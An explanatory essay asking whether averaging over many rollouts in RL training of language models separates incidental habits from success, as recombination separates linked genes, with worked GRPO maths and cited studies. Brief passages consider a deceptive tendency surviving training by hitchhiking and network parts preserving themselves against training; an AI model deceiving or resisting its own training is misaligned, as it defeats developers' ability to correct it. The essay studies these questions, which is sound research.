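# Does averaging over many rollouts separate incidental habits from success, as recombination separates linked genes?

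## What do recombination and batch averaging each do?

Genetic hitchhiking is the spread of a gene variant that does not benefit its carriers but sits close to a beneficial variant on the same chromosome. Recombination limits hitchhiking. When an organism makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, which creates new combinations of variants and may separate the useless variant from the useful one.

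Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, raises a similar problem. A rollout is one complete attempt that the model samples in answer to a training prompt. A rollout that earns a high reward also contains things that did not help earn it, such as detours that led nowhere. The training update makes the whole rollout more likely, so a habit (any recognisable feature of rollouts, such as a phrase, a format or a way of reasoning) could spread merely because it accompanied success. Some people who write about AI training think this is a minor worry because the update averages over many rollouts. They think averaging should separate incidental habits, which do not themselves change the reward, from the behaviour that does, much as recombination separates linked genes.

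### Two genes and the association between them

Suppose a new variant, A, appears on one chromosome in a plant population and helps roots cope with salty soil. Nearby on the same chromosome is a variant B, which puts a faint stripe on the petals and has no effect on survival or seed production. B was already on 20% of the population's chromosomes, and A happened to arise on one of them. Plants with A leave more seed, so copies of that chromosome multiply. If nothing ever separates the two variants, every copy of A comes with B. When A has reached half of all chromosomes, B has reached 60%, because it is on every chromosome with A and a fifth of the rest. When A has reached every chromosome, so has B. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974) described this process and named it hitch-hiking in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*.

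Geneticists keep two ideas apart here. Linkage is a matter of position: two places lie close together on a chromosome, so offspring usually inherit both from the same parental chromosome. Linkage disequilibrium is a matter of statistics: in the population as a whole, variants at the two places occur together more often, or less often, than their separate frequencies predict. The usual measure is

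D = P(AB) − P(A)P(B),

where P(AB) is the share of chromosomes that carry both variants. In the example, at the moment when A has reached one half, P(AB) = 0.5, P(A) = 0.5 and P(B) = 0.6, so D = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Linked variants that have had long enough to mix can have a D of zero, and in a small population chance alone can produce a nonzero D between variants on different chromosomes.

D also sets the speed of hitchhiking. If a chromosome with A leaves 1 + s copies for every copy that a chromosome without it leaves, then one generation of selection changes the frequency of B by

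sD / (1 + sP(A)).

With s = 0.1 and the figures above, B's frequency rises by about two percentage points in a generation, even though B does not benefit the plant. When D = 0, selection for A does not change B's frequency, however strong it is.

Recombination acts on D. Let r be the probability that a chromosome in the next generation takes its first place from one parental chromosome and its second place from the other. For places on different chromosomes, or far apart on the same one, r is 0.5; for close neighbours it is near zero. A chromosome in the next generation can carry both variants in two ways. With probability 1 − r it is an unbroken copy, and has both with probability P(AB). With probability r it is a new combination, and if the plants mate at random its two parts are independent draws, so it has both with probability P(A)P(B). Adding the two cases and subtracting P(A)P(B),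 which recombination leaves unchanged, gives a new D equal to (1 − r) times the old one. After t generations,

D_t = (1 − r)^t D_0.

The same expression appears in *Linkage disequilibrium measures for fine-scale mapping of disease loci are revisited*, under the assumption that the variants' frequencies stay constant.

Suppose the salt washes out of the soil when D is 0.2, so that A no longer has an advantage and only recombination changes D. If r = 0.5, D falls to 0.1 after one generation, 0.05 after two and about 0.0002 after ten. If r = 0.01, D is still 0.18 after ten generations, takes 69 generations to halve, and is about 0.07 after a hundred. B stays at 60% throughout. Recombination stops B from rising further because of its link to A, but it does not return B to 20%. It lets selection act on B separately, so if the stripe slightly reduced fitness, selection could now begin to act against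 it.

The review *Microbial Experimental Evolution* describes experiments with yeast, which can reproduce with or without sex. In populations that did not recombine, clearly harmful mutations reached fixation, meaning every member carried them, because a strongly beneficial mutation on the same genome masked their harmful effects. Recombination in other populations separated the harmful mutations from the beneficial ones, and selection removed the harmful ones.

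Another yeast experiment is harder to interpret. Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011), in *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, followed a variant that raises the mutation rate, so new beneficial mutations tend to arise in cells that carry it. The variant rose in every asexual population of diploid cells (cells with two sets of chromosomes), in some cases nearly to fixation within 150 generations, and declined towards loss in every sexual one. But it also declined in asexual populations of haploid cells, which have one set, and it had an immediate fitness disadvantage large enough to explain its decline without recombination.

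The amount of hitchhiking depends on how r compares with s. In the plant example, with s = 0.1 and a population of 1,000 chromosomes, A needs about 145 generations to go from a single copy to near fixation. Over that time, a given line of descent has a 23% chance of no recombination between the two places if r = 0.01, and a 99% chance if r = 0.0001. Variants close to A therefore tend to spread with it, while distant ones tend to separate from it. *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* describes this pattern in fruit-fly genomes, where regions with little recombination, such as those around the centromeres, have unusually little variation within the species. Lower mutation rates in these regions would also reduce divergence from a sibling species, but that divergence hardly depends on recombination.

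### One step of reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. The model is therefore a policy, a probability distribution over next tokens and so over whole rollouts. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the policy earns more reward.

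*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm of this kind. For each prompt, such as a mathematics problem, the model samples a group of rollouts. A checker gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then computes each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. If 3 of 100 rollouts are correct, the average is 0.03, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.97 and each wrong one has −0.03. GRPO also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which here gives about 5.7 and −0.18 and doesn't change their ratio.

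The update, called a policy gradient, is then

g = (1/N) Σ (R_i − b) ∇ log π(rollout_i),

where N is the number of rollouts, R_i is the reward of rollout i, b is the baseline (here the group average) and π(rollout_i) is the probability that the policy gives to that rollout. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient: the direction in which to move the parameters so as to raise the quantity that follows it most quickly. Each rollout thus pushes the parameters towards making itself more likely if it beat the average and less likely if it fell short.

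Over many rollouts, the average of R_i ∇ log π(rollout_i) equals the gradient of the expected reward, so the average update moves in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Subtracting a fixed baseline from R_i does not change that direction, because ∇ log π averages to zero, but it makes the estimate less noisy.

The probability of a rollout is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the same number, R_i − b, multiplies every term. An opening greeting therefore receives the same weight as the sentence that solved the problem. Chen and colleagues note that in GRPO every token has the same advantage as its rollout, regardless of its position.

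The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy objected to this in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A model may try several wrong approaches before it reaches the right answer, and the update will then encourage those approaches too. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw" because a minute or more of work yields one number, which the algorithm applies to everything the model did.

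### The case for averaging

The standard reply is that one rollout is weak evidence, and the update depends on all of them together. Suppose Karpathy's wrong alley appears in 1 of the 3 correct rollouts in the group of 100, and in 60 of the 97 wrong ones. The correct rollout pushes its probability up with weight 0.97, while the wrong ones push it down with a combined weight of 60 × 0.03 = 1.8. The net push is downwards, even though the update rewarded every token in the successful rollout that contained the mistake.

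Some contributors to online discussions of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) have turned this reply into a comparison with genetics. One commenter considered whether a tendency to deceive could survive training on human feedback the way harmful recessive variants survive in a population, by accompanying a beneficial counterpart. The commenter thought the comparison failed because parts of a DNA strand stick together and pass to offspring in bulk, which makes hitchhiking common in evolution, whereas the parameters of a neural network are far less tightly bundled. Some parameters might move together for a while, but the commenter expected this to be temporary and uncommon, while admitting to not really knowing. Another participant argued that evolution can pool what different individuals have found only through sex, and inefficiently,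 whereas a training update can add up the gradients of many rollouts and produce one model that has learned from all of them. Elsewhere in these discussions, a list of differences between evolution and gradient descent includes both sex and genetic hitchhiking as things that only evolution has.

The remark about combination seems correct but incomplete. Recombination does two jobs. It brings together useful variants that arose in different lineages, and it separates useful variants from the useless or harmful ones beside them. The review of yeast experiments also describes the first job: without recombination, beneficial mutations in different lineages cannot end up in the same genome and have to compete. Averaging does something equivalent, since tricks from different rollouts change the same parameters. It does not follow that averaging also separates useful variants from their neighbors,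 which is the job that matters for incidental habits.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) defends the update in more detail. It asks how reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps when it gets perhaps one bit from a rollout of many thousands of tokens. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each next token of a large body of text, gets information from every token. The proposed answer is that the one bit is "all signal", because it concerns exactly what training is meant to improve. Fine-tuning a model to imitate its own successful rollouts, by contrast, produces gradients for "all kinds of incidental behaviours" that drown out the useful part. Larger batches (a batch is the set of rollouts used for one update) further raise the ratio of signal to noise.

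This argument needs care when applied to habits. The essay sets aside badly specified rewards and concedes that the signal may have high variance. More importantly, imitating only the successful rollouts for a prompt amounts to using the formula above with b = 0, apart from an overall scale, and the choice of baseline doesn't change the average direction of a small first step on fresh rollouts. For such a step, the two updates differ in noise, and if one encourages an incidental habit on average, so does the other. Repeated imitation may well work less well in practice, as the essay reports, but that doesn't show that the policy gradient leaves incidental habits out.

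### The case against

Holly Elmore, who holds a doctorate in evolutionary biology, takes the opposite view in *Genes did misalignment first*: "There is no direct analogy to recombination in gradient descent." Elmore is interested in selfish genetic elements, which spread at the expense of the organism that carries them, and in whether part of a neural network might similarly preserve itself against training. Recombination keeps such elements in check because a gene meets new partners every generation, so in the long run it does best by contributing to a good organism, whatever other genes accompany it. Recombination also lets selection act on variants separately, instead of always on the same genetic background.

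A commenter on Elmore's essay doubted that training has no counterpart to recombination and suggested dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training. Dropout would alter some parts of a self-preserving structure and leave others, making it harder for the parts to rely on each other. The suggestion is reasonable, but it depends on changing which parts of the network work together, not on averaging. Elmore tentatively suggested the task or cost function against which training checks performance, but this is further from recombination than dropout is, and Elmore called the thought "very tenuous".

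*Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that reinforcement learning, like evolution, leaves useless remnants behind, and that much of the reasoning a trained model writes before its answer is such a remnant. The main example is an environment from Andy Arditi and colleagues in which a model approves or rejects loan applications and a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians, determines the reward. Early in training, the model sometimes approves a Canadian for unrelated reasons. The update then strengthens both the approval and the unrelated reasoning that came before it.

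After training, the model's recommendations matched the hidden rule 99.5% of the time. When Arditi made the model answer without written reasoning, they still matched 73.6% of the time with the original instructions, and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Most of the skill evidently did not need the reasoning. The essay attributes the remaining gap to the unfamiliar format, which is plausible, but the same gap would appear if the reasoning still helped somewhat.

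Another result from the same environment is more relevant to averaging. Arditi and colleagues varied the hidden rule and recorded how often the model mentioned the relevant attribute, such as the applicant's income, before and after training. Training tended to make these mentions more frequent if they were initially associated with correct answers, and to suppress them if they were associated with wrong ones. For example, mentioning income is associated with wrong answers when the rule approves only applicants with negative net income, because a model that brings up income will usually treat a high one as a good sign.

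### What the average measures

A small calculation shows why. Imagine that one parameter does nothing except set the probability p that a rollout contains a certain habit, and let h be 1 for rollouts that contain it and 0 for the others. With the usual logistic form for probabilities, the gradient of log π with respect to this parameter is h − p. Put that into the update, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and its average value comes to

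P(success and habit) − P(success)P(habit).

This is the formula for D, with success in place of variant A and the habit in place of variant B. For the wrong alley in the group of 100, it gives 0.01 − 0.03 × 0.61, or about −0.008, which matches the earlier net push of −0.83 divided by 100. The calculation is an idealisation, because a real network has no parameter reserved for a single habit. But it identifies the quantity on which the averaging argument depends and makes the comparison with genetics more exact.

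| Population genetics | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Individual | Rollout |
| Gene variant | Habit |
| Fitness | Reward, relative to the group average |
| Population | Batch of rollouts |
| Stretch of chromosome that offspring inherit whole | Rollout, whose tokens all share one advantage |
| D between a useful and a neutral variant | Association between success and a habit |
| Drift: change in frequency from finite sampling | Chance differences between finite batches |
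| Recombination | Nothing in the averaging step |

The correspondence between population and batch is loose, since rollouts leave no offspring. The next batch comes from the updated policy, which corresponds to the gene pool. The row on inheritance in bulk also partly addresses the forum comment. The commenter looked for bundles among the parameters, but the rollout itself is a bundle, because one score raises or lowers the probability of all its tokens.

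The analogy fails in the last row because recombination changes D, whereas averaging only estimates it. Suppose that 30 of 100 rollouts succeed, and that all 30 successes and none of the failures begin by restating the problem. Suppose also that restating the problem contributes nothing, and the policy just tends to do it when it takes the approach that works. The association is 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging over 10,000 rollouts from the same policy would estimate the association more precisely, but it would still be 0.21, and the update would still encourage restating the problem.

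Successes without the habit and failures with it would show that the habit is incidental, but the batch has neither. Averaging cannot add them, because it only summarises the rollouts that the model sampled. In a population with the same frequencies and r = 0.5, one generation of recombination would create the equivalent combinations, raising the share that carries the useful variant without its companion from zero to 10.5%.

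Reinforcement learning gets new combinations from sampling rollouts. A policy that usually restates the problem before taking the working approach may sometimes skip the restatement, and the average then gives that rollout full credit. But how often this happens depends on the policy. If it has come to produce the two together, it will keep doing so in each new batch, much as a chromosome with r near zero passes on its variants together. If it produces them independently, only chance can pair them in a given batch, and such pairings matter less in a larger batch. Chance can still matter in practice because real updates use finitely many rollouts, and *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* points out that finite samples can produce behaviour that does not show in the full gradient.

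A larger batch resembles a larger population. Elmore compares the huge populations of bacteria to high-resolution data for natural selection, which can then remove even mildly harmful variants. A large batch similarly gives a more precise estimate of a habit's association with reward. But size does not stop hitchhiking. Maynard Smith and Haigh estimated that hitchhiking affects neutral variation more than drift does in populations of a million or more, and perhaps of ten thousand or more. In bacteria and other organisms that do not recombine, a single favourable mutation can wipe out variation along an entire chromosome.

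## Does averaging cancel habits that accompany success only by chance?

Averaging works best on habits that the policy produces independently of whatever earns the reward. The expected update provably leaves such a habit unchanged, and actual updates deviate less from the expected one as the number of rollouts grows.

### The average push on a neutral choice

Suppose a model has written half of a solution and its next token will be "So" or "Thus". It writes "So" with probability 0.7, and the choice doesn't affect its chance of answering correctly. Suppose also that a single parameter sets this probability, in the logistic form used above for habits. Each "So" then pushes the parameter by 0.3 times the reward, and each "Thus" by −0.7 times the reward. The model writes "So" more often, but each "So" moves the parameter less. Because the average reward is the same after either token, the average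 push is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7, which is zero.

The same is true for any number of possible tokens and any network. We write s for the text so far and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to token a after s.

1. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π(a|s) = ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s).
2. To average over the tokens that the policy might draw, weight each by π(a|s). This cancels the denominator, so Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s).
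3. The probabilities in any context sum to one, and a constant has a gradient of zero, so Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0.

Now let Q(s, a) be the average reward of rollouts that begin with the text s, continue with token a, and then go on as the policy usually does. The average push from the choice at this point is

Σ π(a|s) (Q(s, a) − b) ∇ log π(a|s).

If the choice has no effect on reward, Q(s, a) is the same number for every token. That number and the baseline b both factor out of the sum, and the remaining sum is zero by step 3. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) uses the three steps to show that subtracting a baseline does not bias the update. The same reasoning applies to a neutral choice because the whole reward then behaves like a baseline.

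"No effect" here means no effect on the average reward, given the text before the choice and the policy's usual way of continuing. If the model is more likely to write a careful proof after "Thus" than after another word, then "Thus" isn't neutral. The result also covers only the part of the training update that comes from the neutral choice itself. A habit that tends to follow an earlier, rewarded choice can become more common just because that choice does.

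### The policy runs a randomised experiment

The cancellation depends on how the token is chosen. In a collection of solutions written by people, "Thus" might accompany correct answers because trained mathematicians use it more. In a rollout, a random number generator picks the token using probabilities the model has computed from the text so far, so the draw cannot be influenced by whether the model will have a good idea later. Rollouts that share the same text and then differ in this one draw are therefore comparable, like two groups of patients assigned to a drug or no drug by coin toss.

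The experimenter also knows the probability of each token that the policy draws. The update divides by this probability, as Step 1 shows, so a rare choice counts for more each time it occurs. Survey statisticians similarly give extra weight to respondents from undersampled groups.

GRPO's comparison of rollouts within a group works this way. *MulFeRL* (2026) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1 and a group contains both successes and failures, the GRPO gradient is a positive multiple of the difference between the average of ∇ log π over the successes and its average over the failures. The proof ignores the clipping and penalty terms used in practice. For a habit with its own parameter, the difference is the habit's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures. Because all rollouts in a group answer the same prompt, a habit gets no credit for appearing mostly on easy prompts.

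Two rollouts for the same prompt usually diverge within a few tokens. By the five-hundredth token each has its own text, so the experiment at that point has only one subject. Its result averages to zero over all the rollouts that could have happened, but no other rollout in the group offsets it at exactly that point. The cancellation has to come from many such one-subject experiments, at different places in different rollouts, that push the same parameters in opposite directions.

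### Full credit in one rollout, none on average

Two theoretical papers disagree on whether one score per rollout is enough. Mishra and colleagues say GRPO fails at credit assignment because it gives every token equal credit. He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, argue that algorithms such as GRPO can still model the contribution of individual tokens.

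The proof by He and colleagues assumes that every token has a true but unobservable reward, and that the score for the whole response is the sum of these rewards. Each token should then be credited with the rewards from that token onwards. GRPO instead multiplies the token's gradient by the total, which includes the rewards of earlier tokens. But the preceding text determines those earlier rewards, so they act as a baseline and contribute zero on average. The total score therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the update that the hidden token rewards would have given. He and colleagues find it "sort of counter-intuitive" that identical weights can do this, and they concede an "apparent margin of error" when a single sampled rollout is used in place of the average.

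The two results are compatible because one describes a single rollout and the other describes the average over all the rollouts that the policy might produce. Mishra and colleagues also suggest that uniform credit teaches models whole templates, which might explain why models struggle to recombine successful reasoning patterns. They do not test this, and uniform credit within a single rollout does not imply that models still learn whole templates after averaging over rollouts.

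Uniform credit does make updates less precise. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) points out that rewards a token cannot affect add noise to its update and no signal. When rewards arrive throughout a rollout, crediting each token only with the rewards that come after it roughly halves the noise from rewards. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, because every token precedes it.

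A better baseline would help there. If filler comes after the decisive step, when the answer is certain to be right, the expected reward at that point is 1. With that as the baseline, the rollout's advantage is zero and the filler gets no push. If the baseline is instead a group average of 0.5, the advantage is 0.5, and the filler gets a push that cancels only over many rollouts. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward at each point. He and colleagues propose sampling extra continuations from points along the rollout instead, and they conjecture that both methods would give smoother updates than GRPO. GRPO avoids the extra computation of either method and relies more heavily on averaging.

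### How much noise a real batch leaves

Suppose a policy succeeds half the time and a neutral habit appears in half of its rollouts. Each rollout contributes (R − 0.5)(h − 0.5) to the estimated association between habit and success, where R is the reward and h is 1 if the habit is present and 0 otherwise. The contribution is 0.25 for a success with the habit or a failure without it, and −0.25 in the other two cases. The four cases are equally likely, so the contribution has mean zero and standard deviation 0.25. The average over N rollouts has standard deviation 0.25/√N.

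With 16 rollouts this is 0.0625, which a small imbalance can produce. If 8 of the 16 succeed, and the habit appears in 5 of the successes and 3 of the failures, the estimated association is exactly 0.0625.

A habit that really helps might also appear in half of the rollouts (p = 0.5), but with a success rate of 55% when it is present and 45% when it is absent. Its true association with success is then p(1 − p) times the difference in success rates, or 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025.

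| Rollouts in the update | Noise on a neutral habit (one standard deviation) | Signal for the useful habit | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| 256 | 0.0156 | 0.025 | 1.6 |
| 1,024 | 0.0078 | 0.025 | 3.2 |

In a single update from 16 rollouts, a neutral habit has about a 40% chance of getting a larger upward push than the useful habit gets on average. With 1,024 rollouts the chance is below one in a thousand. (GRPO's baseline includes each rollout's own reward, which shrinks a true association by a factor of (N − 1)/N, but a neutral habit still gets zero on average.)

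As long as the frequencies stay close to where they began, K updates push the useful habit by K × 0.025 in total. The pushes on the neutral habit are independent and partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of √K × 0.25/√N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 0.1 × √(KN), which depends only on the total number of rollouts. If the steps are small, 64 updates of 16 rollouts separate the two habits as well as one update of 1,024.

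Suppose that each update adds the push to the habit's parameter, the log-odds that the habit appears. After 100 updates of 16 rollouts, the useful habit would rise from 50% to about 86% of rollouts. The neutral habit, which also starts at 50%, would end between 35% and 65% in about two runs out of three. Averaging therefore favours the useful habit but does not keep the neutral one at 50%.

A model also has many neutral habits. About one in 700 should end up three standard deviations above its starting point by luck alone, and in this example that is nearly as far as the useful habit moved. Anyone who searches a trained model for odd phrases that have become common will therefore find some, even if the average push on each was zero.

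Averaging also works less well for rare habits. If the useful habit appears in 1% of rollouts instead of half, its signal falls from 0.025 to about 0.001. The noise falls by less, so reaching the same signal-to-noise ratio takes about 25 times as many rollouts.

Mishra and colleagues offer some evidence that larger groups help in practice. They trained a small language model, Nemotron-4B, on school mathematics problems with groups of 2, 4 and 8 rollouts. The model learned faster with larger groups, which they attribute to better estimates of the difference between successes and failures. They tested one model with three random seeds and measured accuracy, not incidental habits.

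### Recombination as an average

In evolution strategies, a branch of evolutionary computation, recombination is an average. An evolution strategy searches for a good list of numbers, such as the dimensions of a machine part. In each generation it makes λ copies of the current list, adds random changes to each, scores them and keeps the best μ. It then averages these μ parents number by number, a step called intermediate recombination, and starts the next generation from the average.

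Hans-Georg Beyer's explanation of why recombination works is close to the averaging argument about language models. His hypothesis, which he named genetic repair, is that recombination keeps what the selected parents have in common and cancels what differs between them (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002, *Evolution Strategies*). It rivals the older building-block hypothesis, which holds that recombination joins different good features from different parents.

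Each parent's random change has a part that points towards the optimum and a harmful sideways part, written h. Selection favours copies with a large first part, so the selected parents share it and the average preserves it. The sideways parts point in nearly independent directions, so averaging μ parents shortens them by a factor of up to √μ. Beyer and Schwefel give an example where each of the four best copies is worse than the original, yet their average is better.

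The progress-rate law puts this into numbers. It applies to a test problem called the sphere model, in which the score depends only on the distance to the optimum. If the list is very long and the scores contain no noise, the law is

φ* = cσ* − σ*²/(2μ).

Here φ* is the expected progress towards the optimum in one generation, and σ* is the size of the random changes, both rescaled for the length of the list and the remaining distance. The coefficient c depends on how strict the selection is. The first term is the gain from moving in the right direction, and the second is the loss from moving sideways.

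Only the loss contains 1/μ. If c = 1.2 and σ* = 2, the gain is 2.4, and the loss is 2.0 with one selected parent but 0.2 with ten. Averaging thus lets the strategy take larger steps. Progress is greatest when σ* = cμ, where it equals c²μ/2. *Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (μ/μ_I, λ)-ES for Large Population Sizes* (Omeradzic and Beyer, 2024) gives a version for lists of finite length N, in which the gain cannot exceed c√(2N) at any step size, so adding parents eventually brings little further progress. The paper calls the sideways components "selectively neutral" because selection favours neither direction along them.

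Noise in the scores reduces the gain but not the loss. In the more general law that Beyer and Schwefel report, the gain becomes cσ*²/√(σ*² + σ_ε*²), where σ_ε* is the rescaled size of the scoring errors. Selection then picks parents partly for their luck, so their average moves less far in the right direction. The simplest strategy, with one parent and one offspring, gets steadily worse as noise grows, but a strategy with enough parents can still match the efficiency that the simplest one achieves without noise. A language model faces the same kind of noise when its rollouts often succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the choice in question.

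In this theory, averaging does a job that the theory's author calls recombination, and the sideways part shrinks as 1/√μ, just as the noise on a neutral habit shrinks as 1/√N. The theory needs the sideways parts to be independent, which the strategy ensures by drawing each random change separately. Beyer (2002) says in *Genetic repair* that what the selected individuals share is "likely responsible" for their success. This is only likely, because individuals can also share a feature that every copy had before selection, or one that came along with the useful change. Averaging keeps shared features whether or not they helped.

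### Drift, and why averaging cannot undo it

A genetic variant with no effect on fitness still changes in frequency, because each generation is a finite sample of the one before. If 50 of 100 chromosomes carry the variant, 53 might carry it in the next generation, and the generation after that starts from 53%, not 50%. These random changes, called genetic drift, accumulate until every chromosome carries the variant or none does.

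Drift also happens in estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which resemble reinforcement learning more closely than a biological population does. Between iterations, such an algorithm stores a probability for each bit of a string of zeros and ones, rather than a set of individuals. In each iteration it samples a set of strings, picks the best μ and moves each bit's probability towards that bit's average in the picked strings. The simplest versions draw every bit independently, so no two bits are ever linked. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) notes that in these versions the probability for a neutral bit stays at one half on average, but random fluctuations carry it towards 0 or 1, where it tends to stay.

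When the algorithm replaces each probability with the average of μ picked strings, a neutral bit's frequency p changes with variance p(1 − p)/μ per iteration. Doerr and Zheng (2019) prove in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs* that the expected time until the bit is stuck at 0 or 1 is proportional to μ. Making μ ten times larger therefore makes drift about ten times slower but does not prevent it.

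Step size matters even more. If the algorithm moves its probabilities only a fraction ρ of the way towards the new average, a neutral bit takes time proportional to μ/ρ² to drift to an extreme. With μ = 1,000 and full steps (ρ = 1), their bound guarantees a 91% chance that a neutral bit stays between 25% and 75% for 10 iterations, and with ρ = 0.1 the same guarantee holds for 1,000 iterations. Steps a tenth as large slow real learning about tenfold but slow drift a hundredfold, for the same reason that signal grows as K and noise as √K.

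These theorems do not carry over directly to language models. A policy gradient changes the logarithm of a habit's odds, and the random push on a neutral habit weakens as the habit becomes very rare or very common. A habit with its own parameter can approach a frequency of 0 or 100% but never reach it. In both settings, though, a neutral habit's frequency can change even when the expected change is zero, samples are independent and no habits are linked. Experiments with random rewards, under which every habit is neutral, show how large such changes can be in a real model.

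Averaging also does not return a habit to its original probability. Suppose luck has raised the probability of a neutral habit from 50% to 65%. The average push on the habit was zero at 50% and is still zero at 65%, because the proof holds for any probabilities. Larger batches from then on would make the probability wander less, but around 65% rather than 50%.

Recombination has the same limit, which is why the petal stripe in the plant example stayed at 60%. In both settings, something else has to bring the frequency back down. If the habit makes success slightly less likely, the average push on it becomes negative, and enough rollouts will reveal this. Many versions of GRPO also add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. This penalty pulls a neutral habit back towards its old frequency, but it does so by comparing the new model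 with the old one, not by averaging over rollouts.

### Interference between choices

In 1966, William Hill and Alan Robertson described a further problem for finite populations. For example, two useful variants in different lineages compete if the lineages do not recombine, and a chromosome can have both only if one of the mutations happens again on a chromosome that already has the other.

The Hill–Robertson effect is the general form of this. In a finite population, drift and mutation create chance associations between selected variants. On balance, these associations slow selection, because selection quickly removes the helpful ones. When two useful variants occur together, the chromosome carrying both spreads fast and replaces the rest. When they occur on separate chromosomes, the two kinds have similar fitness and can coexist for a long time, so the unhelpful association lasts. For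 any one variant, selection on its neighbours acts as inherited noise.

In reinforcement learning, choices can be paired by chance within a batch, but unlike linked genes, these pairings are mostly not inherited by the next batch. Whether a rollout succeeds depends on many choices, so the others add noise to the estimate of any one choice's value. In a small batch, a good first step may happen to occur only in rollouts that later contain an arithmetic slip, and the update will then undervalue that step. But the model samples the next batch afresh, so the pairing disappears if the policy makes the slip independently of the first step. Similarly, if two useful steps occur independently, each in 10% of rollouts, and never appear together in one batch of 100, about one rollout in the next 100 should contain both.

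This is the best evidence for the comparison with genetics. For choices that the policy makes independently, sampling a new batch works like free recombination, except that it breaks up chance pairings completely, while free recombination only halves them each generation. Averaging within the batch then reduces the effect of any chance pairings in that batch. Implementations often weaken this by taking several optimisation steps on the same batch before sampling again, so all of these steps act on the same chance pairings.

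### Lucky guesses

A correct guess is a success by chance, and GRPO gives it as much credit as a correct solution. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that this misleads training. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a policy that picks at random is right a quarter of the time, so a group of 16 rollouts would contain four correct ones on average without any reasoning. If only one of the 16 is correct, the group has done worse than guessing. Yet because GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, the lone correct rollout gets a weight of √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct rollout in a group with eight correct ones.

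Guessing is possible on many math problems. Wang and colleagues classified about 7,400 training problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, by the form of their answers. They found that 55.95% have answers from a limited set, such as small whole numbers and simple fractions, with 69.2% among the easiest problems and 45.9% among the hardest. A policy that always answered "2" would be right 2.69% of the time. But random guesses would rarely be right, because many of the limited sets are large. Weighting the paper's hit rates by the number of problems in each category gives a random guess about a 1.5% chance. Wang and colleagues also report that a policy choosing at random among the ten most common answers would score 20.6%, but that figure appears to be the share of problems that the ten answers cover between them. If so, a random choice among them would be right about a tenth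 as often.

Giving full credit to lucky guesses can still discourage a model from guessing. Wang and colleagues describe a policy that sometimes reasons its way to the right answer and otherwise guesses. Suppose that it reasons correctly 10% of the time and guesses among four options the other 90%. It then succeeds in 32.5% of rollouts, and more than two thirds of its successes are guesses. But all the reasoned rollouts succeed, and only a quarter of the guessed ones do, so the association between guessing and success is 0.225 − 0.325 × 0.9, or about −0.07. The average update therefore discourages guessing, because the unlucky guesses lower the probability of guessing more than the lucky ones raise it.

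Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't reverse this. In every group that contains both successes and failures, it multiplies the comparison between them by a positive number, and guessing is less common among successes. It also can't introduce a bias for or against a neutral habit, because the weights depend only on the rewards, which carry no information about the habit.

The weight of 3.87 does matter for noise. In a group with one correct rollout, that rollout's weight is about four times the combined random contribution of the other 15. Every neutral habit in it, from its opening phrase to its layout, is reinforced at once, and other groups have to cancel the effect. Dividing by the standard deviation also roughly doubles the influence of such groups relative to evenly split ones. Lucky guesses therefore cause drift, but the calculation gives no reason to expect a steady trend towards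 guessing.

The exception is a question on which the model's reasoning is no better than a guess. Guessing then doesn't lower the expected reward, and may even raise it. An update that encourages guessing is correct for that reward, but the reward doesn't measure what the developers want, and a larger batch would only encourage guessing more reliably.

Wang and colleagues also tested a replacement, SignBalance, which gives every correct rollout the same weight and scales the weights of the wrong ones to balance them. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with groups of 16 rollouts. SignBalance averaged 36.61% over eight mathematics benchmarks, against 34.24% for GRPO. The gains were largest on multiple-choice tests, with 35.43% against 29.53% on AQuA and 71.88% against 65.62% on SAT mathematics. It did worse on MATH-500, which has open-ended answers, scoring 53.60% against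 56.60%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average gain was about one percentage point.

These results are consistent with harm from lucky guesses, but they do not show it directly. The experiments measured accuracy. They did not measure how often the models guessed or, as the paper notes, the growth in reasoning ability. The new weights also reduce the influence of groups with few successes, which could help for reasons unrelated to lucky guesses. All the SAT scores are multiples of 1/64, so the six-point gap is probably a difference of four questions. In the example transcripts the paper compares, the GRPO model derives the right answer and then picks the wrong letter, which is not guessing.

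## Why can a common habit grow when rewards are random?

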